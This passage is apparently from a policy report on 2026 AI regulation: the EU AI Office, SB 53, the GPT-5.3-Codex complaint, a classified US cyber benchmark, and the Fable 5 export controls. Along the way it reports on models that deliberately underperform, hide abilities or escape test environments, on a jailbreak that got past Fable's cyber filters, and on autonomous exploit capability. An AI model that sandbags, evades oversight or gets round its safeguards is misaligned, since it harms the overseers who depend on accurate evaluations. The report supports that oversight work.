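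Their method combines several benchmarks into one score. They start with a table of more than 30 models and their results on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), level 5 of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming). They put the four sets of results on a comparable scale, then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

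Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator then chooses a reference model to set the threshold. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose score is 0.99, as an example.

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would have developers run the tests in stages. A model that scores under 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The next stage sets minimums of 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH, and only models that get through it would need the full calculation. The percentages are illustrative. Here is how three hypothetical models would fare:

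| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Combined score | High-impact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 1.37 | Yes |
| B | 70% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.81 | No |
| C | 64% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 3.42 | No, because it fails the first stage |

Model C would score far above the threshold, but its weaker general knowledge would exempt it before anyone calculated its score. Such an uneven model may be unusual, since results on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But the stages also let a developer avoid regulation by deliberately failing a single test.

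Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage developers from holding back on tests, because customers read the same benchmarks. They would also forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a much better result than the developer with the same stated method, the regulator's result would count. These safeguards seem reasonable for question sets with fixed instructions. The researchers concede that developers could more easily hold back on tests of AI agents, where the result depends heavily on tools.

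The paper recommends updating the threshold every six months and replacing saturated benchmarks, defined as those on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. It already suggested in 2025 that HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models, so the formula was close to needing its first update when it was published.

The legal definition refers to the most advanced models, so the threshold would rise as the frontier advances. Some models would then lose their high-impact status, even though a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so after better models appear. None of the proposed benchmarks measures that kind of help. The method could replace compute as a way of finding models that deserve closer testing, and would probably be more accurate, but regulators couldn't use it to decide what to do about any of them.

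The proposal has not replaced the compute threshold. The Commission published it with a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position, and the proposal leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under the Act. The Commission can add benchmarks to the Act's criteria without new legislation, so it could adopt a similar method later.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

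In the EU, once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Most of the relevant developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

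That chapter requires each signatory to define risk tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the signatory decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The signatory compares the model with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

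The Code also addresses some weaknesses in testing. Signatories must try to draw out at least as much of a model's capability as realistic attackers could, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. They generally also need independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Under the Code, developers define their own tiers, so OpenAI could use its High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind its critical capability levels, even though the two sets don't match. A score can stop a release, but the developer decides which score. The main difference from a purely voluntary policy is that the developer must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the Office can challenge that reasoning.

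### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first choice is technical discussions with developers, and that it would use the formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

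So far the AI Office has mainly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

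In September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Office therefore acted on incidents and gaps in the companies' documents. Its questions were about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, and a higher score on a cyber range would not have answered them.

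It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. If the Act doesn't cover these models, even a perfect capability scale wouldn't give the Office authority over one that escaped and caused harm.

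Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the Office's AI safety unit at 40, most of whom have technical backgrounds. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With its current staff, the Office probably has to rely on developers' own tests for most models and do its own testing on only a few.

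### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

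- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition specifies how much harm counts but not how likely it must be, so it is only half of a risk threshold. It also leaves out much cyber harm, including the many small crimes that dominated Anterola and colleagues' estimate. An attack that a criminal closely supervises would also fall outside the second category, however much the model helped.

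SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the developer may not make false or misleading statements about such risks or about its compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

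The law makes companies keep the promises in their own frameworks, so a label that a company invents for its own use can have legal consequences. Suppose companies A and B release equally capable hacking models. In its framework, A promises to add monitoring to any model it rates High, while B says only that it "may consider" further measures. If both companies rate their models High and release them without monitoring, only A has broken the law. A would also have complied if it had rated its model one level lower in good faith. This gives companies a reason to promise less and to be slow to assign a high level. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

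*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach of California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving officials some power to check that evidence. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, officials will find it much easier to check whether a company followed its framework than whether it assigned the right level.

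The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have made capability evidence central to release decisions, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Under the final version, as in California, a capability score matters mainly through its role in the developer's own framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

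### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model. It also withheld full access from developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, as Fortune (2026) reported.

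The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, still accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Its complaint was about a different set of safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework also called for protection against a model rated High that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

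OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the additional safeguards only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

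The Midas Project replied that a company that finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before a release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The objection about timing is strong. If a company can settle the meaning of its framework in the same document that announces a release, the framework hardly limits that release. The objection about autonomy is weaker evidence of a violation, because leading a benchmark shows only that a model outperformed others, and the framework would have to define how much autonomy is too much. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Even if OpenAI's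 interpretation is correct, its legal position depends on a measurement it can't yet make reliably.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A court or regulator that took up the case would first have to interpret OpenAI's framework. It might never need to look at a cyber score, because both sides accepted the High rating. A common scale could have helped with the remaining dispute if it had defined a level of autonomy and a test for it.

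### The classified US benchmark

The federal government has taken nearly the opposite approach. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

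The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Section 3 rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

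This is the only one of the four regimes officially triggered by a capability measurement. The NSA is well placed to judge what a skilled attacker could do with a model, and secrecy keeps the test out of training data. But secrecy also makes the result hard to defend. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria. If the NSA put K just above the cut-off, K's developer might not be able to learn whether a few more failures would have changed the result, or why the cut-off is where it is. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require this or provide for an appeal.

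The designation also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but couldn't hack, would not qualify.

The consequences of a designation are vague as well. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define trusted partners or limit how long they can have a model before everyone else. The 30 days come before release to these partners, and public release may come later. In theory, the government and a few companies could keep a model to themselves indefinitely. They would need the developer's cooperation, because the order cites no law that lets officials compel it. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without such a law. But developers may not feel entirely free to refuse, because officials have other powers. Ten days after the order, they used export controls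 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it. It briefed major AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Democratic senators called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. The framework initially exempted open-weight models, but the White House was reportedly planning to include them once they reached frontier capabilities. Including them would close a significant gap, since early testing is most valuable for models that developers cannot withdraw after release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unavailable.

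The independence of the government's civilian testers has also come into question. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a result. But when a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the testers, and that is harder if the testers answer to officials who also negotiate with the companies.

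### The deadline for external auditors

A separate White House programme doesn't use capability levels. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four safety commitments but no dates. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees the commitments. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in October, and Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it told AI companies to report incidents.

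The dates came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

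The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The deadlines are the same for every signatory, so Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, has the same timetable as OpenAI. This avoids arguments over which models are dangerous enough to count, but a company with a much more dangerous model has no additional duties.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company will write its own standards, and an auditor could confirm that the company follows them, much as California checks whether a company follows its framework. To judge whether the standards are strict enough for a particular model, the auditor would need an outside measure of what the model can do, and the companies might prefer to hire an auditor who doesn't ask for one.

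## How regulators acted on developers' reports and labels in 2026

US officials acted on three AI releases in 2026 before the classified cyber threshold was ready. In April they warned banks about a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. In June they forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back its next release.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April

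Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the model went first to 12 American technology and finance companies, and then to about 40 software companies. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, the companies would use it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

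The same day, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. In another test, the models attacked about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash they caused on a five-tier scale, where the fifth tier meant complete control over what the program runs. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and no higher, while Mythos Preview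 reached the fifth on ten targets. No authority had attached a duty to any of the tiers, and Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its own thresholds two months earlier.

Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints that will let people confirm later that it had the findings in April. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

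Financial authorities acted before Anthropic's claims had been verified. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury to make sure that banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the meeting to Anthropic's earlier discussions with the government. Officials may therefore have known more than the public did, but much of that information probably also came from Anthropic. Reuters (2026) reported that by 12 April the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury were in urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity agency.

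AISI published the first official test results about a week after the announcement. They confirmed a sharp improvement, but AISI's conclusion was narrower than Anthropic's. AISI found that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and its tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

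In May, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the three British financial authorities jointly warned that current frontier models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner's cyber abilities, at greater speed and lower cost. The warning covered a class of models rather than one company's product, and the authorities could by then draw on AISI's results.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at tests of an early internal version of Mythos Preview,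 which had the same name as the newer version but quite different abilities. Glasswing companies had received the newer version in April, but AISI did not test it until May, so AISI's first results had understated the abilities of the model those companies were using.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving Glasswing companies up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

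Anthropic was right about exploits, but its claim about finding flaws is still uncertain. The authorities' response was reasonable even before anyone knew this, because telling banks to check their defences had little downside and would have been useful even if the model had been only half as good as Anthropic said. Only Anthropic restricted who could use the model.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

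On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous cyber requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for approved organisations. US officials and AISI had reviewed Fable before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Politico that the government had not objected.

Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's filters. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The next day they asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A White House official said they begged the company for hours, but a person close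 to Anthropic said it got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

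Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Newstimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't identify any military intelligence use, and that his order covered foreigners from every country.

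The order applied to two named products and did not mention a level of capability. It did not cover Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. It also gave Anthropic no test it could pass to have the restrictions lifted. If the order had restricted any public model that could complete a certain attack despite its safeguards, Anthropic could have strengthened Fable's filters and shown that the attack no longer worked. Instead, it had to persuade officials to change their minds.

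### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and it had revealed a few minor, known flaws. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak that would open up a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

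Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon had got Fable to write code exploiting one of them. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do this too, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The other models reproduced only what Amazon had obtained. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because the same technique might have unlocked more. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's account contradicts this, and neither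 side has published enough for outsiders to tell which is right.

A fairly simple test could have helped. Suppose testers choose 20 hacking tasks, of which Mythos 5 can do 15 and Opus 4.8 only three, and give them to Fable using the jailbreak. If Fable solves four, the jailbreak adds almost nothing to what people can already get from Opus 4.8, but if it solves 14, the filters have failed. There is no public sign that anyone ran such a test before the order.

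Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak's severity. One complained to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. The second reason would have applied to any other model with the same abilities.

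In July members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law didn't require them to review this kind of letter. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job.

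The government has not published a CAISI assessment that supports the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work justified the order, although strong safeguards can still have one serious vulnerability.

### How the restrictions ended

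On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Restoring this version first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they knew who these users were.

He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear what had changed officials' minds. The filter might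 have persuaded them, or the promises alone might have been enough.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Shortly before the planned release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and what the model could do. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

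Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and foreign governments could use GPT-5.6. They approved customers case by case, but the criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

The preview covered three models of different strengths, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the limit applied to the whole GPT-5.6 series. A limit based on capability would probably have separated Terra from Sol, the strongest of the three. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and GPT-5.5 was already available to the public. Still, Terra may have been better at hacking than its general performance suggests, or officials may have worried about the lower price.

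The White House had cleared the series by 8 July, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The tests apparently played some part in the decision, but officials did not say what they had measured or what result would have kept the models restricted.

### What a scale would have changed

Officials may have made these decisions in response to developers' descriptions and product names because they had no agreed measure of dangerous capability. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), made a version of this argument about Anthropic, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. White House officials had heard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compare the dangers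 of its technology to a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled when he would not withdraw Fable.

The lack of a graded scale probably had little effect on regulators' decisions in April. A level from AISI on 7 April would have helped regulators tell banks how worried to be and whether the warning also applied to other companies' models. But they would almost certainly still have warned the banks, since Anthropic's report turned out to be largely right.

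In June, both sides agreed that the model under Fable's filters was extremely good at hacking, but they disagreed about how much of that ability the jailbreak released. A capability scale would not have settled this dispute. They needed a measure of the jailbreak's severity, which Anthropic and several partners began to draft after the order. A capability scale could still have shown that it was inconsistent to restrict Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview.

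A published threshold would have made the most difference to GPT-5.6. Officials were worried about what the models could do, they had time to test them, and OpenAI was cooperating. The threshold would have let OpenAI find out before the launch whether Terra needed the same restrictions as Sol, and which results would end them. Officials could still have asked for a delay, but they would have had to explain why a model below the threshold needed one.

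### Other explanations

The administration's dispute with Anthropic is an obvious alternative explanation for the June export controls. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had called Anthropic "woke", denied that the dispute had anything to do with the controls.

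Another, more specific source of distrust was access to Mythos. The government had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic says that it cut off the company when the government asked, and that officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

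Unlike the jailbreak, this account explains why the order restricted foreigners in particular and why it covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer filters to get past. If the NSA wanted export controls before anyone had jailbroken Fable, the lack of a graded scale can't be the main reason for those controls.

Officials restricted OpenAI, with which they were on good terms, as well as Anthropic, so hostility towards Anthropic explains less than it seems to. That hostility may be why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. But Anthropic had also received a request first and made no commitment to comply. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that the company had not taken the administration's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

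Thin staffing probably made the decisions worse. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was supposed to help design the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and now had an "almost vibes-based system". But the NSA and CAISI did have people who could test models, so staffing doesn't explain why the order came within about a day of Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Using a graded scale would also have required these people to run the tests.

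Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Kessler said the government independently assesses frontier models. If the NSA tested the jailbreak on 12 June and found that it released most of Mythos 5's abilities, officials did base their decision on a measurement, but the public can't see it. The lack of a published level is therefore only weak evidence that officials didn't have one.

The order may also have been a sensible precaution. Under the formula for weighing the two possible mistakes, an official who saw a 10 percent chance that the jailbreak was serious should have suspended Fable if leaving a seriously jailbroken model online would do more than nine times as much harm as a needless suspension. That much harm is plausible for a model that could help criminals attack banks, and officials could reverse a suspension within days.

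However, the case for a suspension depends on how much harm it would prevent. If criminals could do the same things with GPT-5.5, taking Fable offline would prevent very little. This was Anthropic's central objection, and officials never published an answer to it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to fix their own systems. Precaution could justify taking Fable offline for a few days of testing, but restricting both models for two weeks without giving a reason is much harder to defend.

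The lack of a graded scale therefore seems to explain the treatment of GPT-5.6 well, but it explains at most a small part of what happened in June, when distrust over who had access to Mythos probably mattered more. In April officials had little choice but to rely on Anthropic, and doing so worked reasonably well.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Ten days after the June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restrictions on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later requests were voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI began its limited preview. The two think tanks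 are on opposite sides of American politics, so partisanship alone can't explain their agreement.

The critics' best evidence came from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if the companies did not follow the process in the executive order. A company that hears this has good reason to treat the process as compulsory.

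The administration's defenders can point out that it used the controls once, called them a last resort and withdrew them after 18 days. Sacks said they were not an attempt to control the industry more broadly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

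The government may not have had the legal power to do more. Commerce had sent private letters imposing licence requirements before, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but Fable's users never receive the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review therefore says that treating ordinary use as an export is a considerable stretch. One lawsuit had challenged the order by 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

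The critics are right about June and July, when Anthropic literally needed a licence and OpenAI waited for the government's approval because it could see what might happen if it didn't. It is less clear that this was a licensing system, because such systems normally have published criteria, a way to apply and a right of appeal, none of which the two companies had. The software industry's trade association said there was a "real need for a formal process", but industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case it responded with more export controls.

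## Rating the severity of jailbreaks

Two weeks after the export controls on Claude Fable 5 began, the severity of the jailbreak that preceded them was still contested, as the think tank CNAS (2026) noted. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing companies (Quartz, 2026).

The scale grades ways around a model's safeguards. Regulators also need a grade for the model itself. Suppose model X can take over a well-defended company network, while model Y can only break into home routers. A jailbreak that defeats all of Y's filters unlocks very little dangerous capability, but one that unlocks a tenth of X's may be serious. A capability score, measured with the filters off, indicates the most that any jailbreak could unlock, while a severity grade indicates how much a particular jailbreak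 does unlock and how easily.

A grade is also more useful than knowing only that somebody has jailbroken a model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A ban on models that can be jailbroken would therefore apply to all models.

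### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from level 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to level 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers start by rating the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
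| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can look it up |

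The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, so a jailbreak scores lower on it if only an expert hacker could pick out the few outputs that work. The third axis, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill with language models.

The scorers add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They may then use their judgement to raise the level, but not to lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, is more dangerous in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks, or revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

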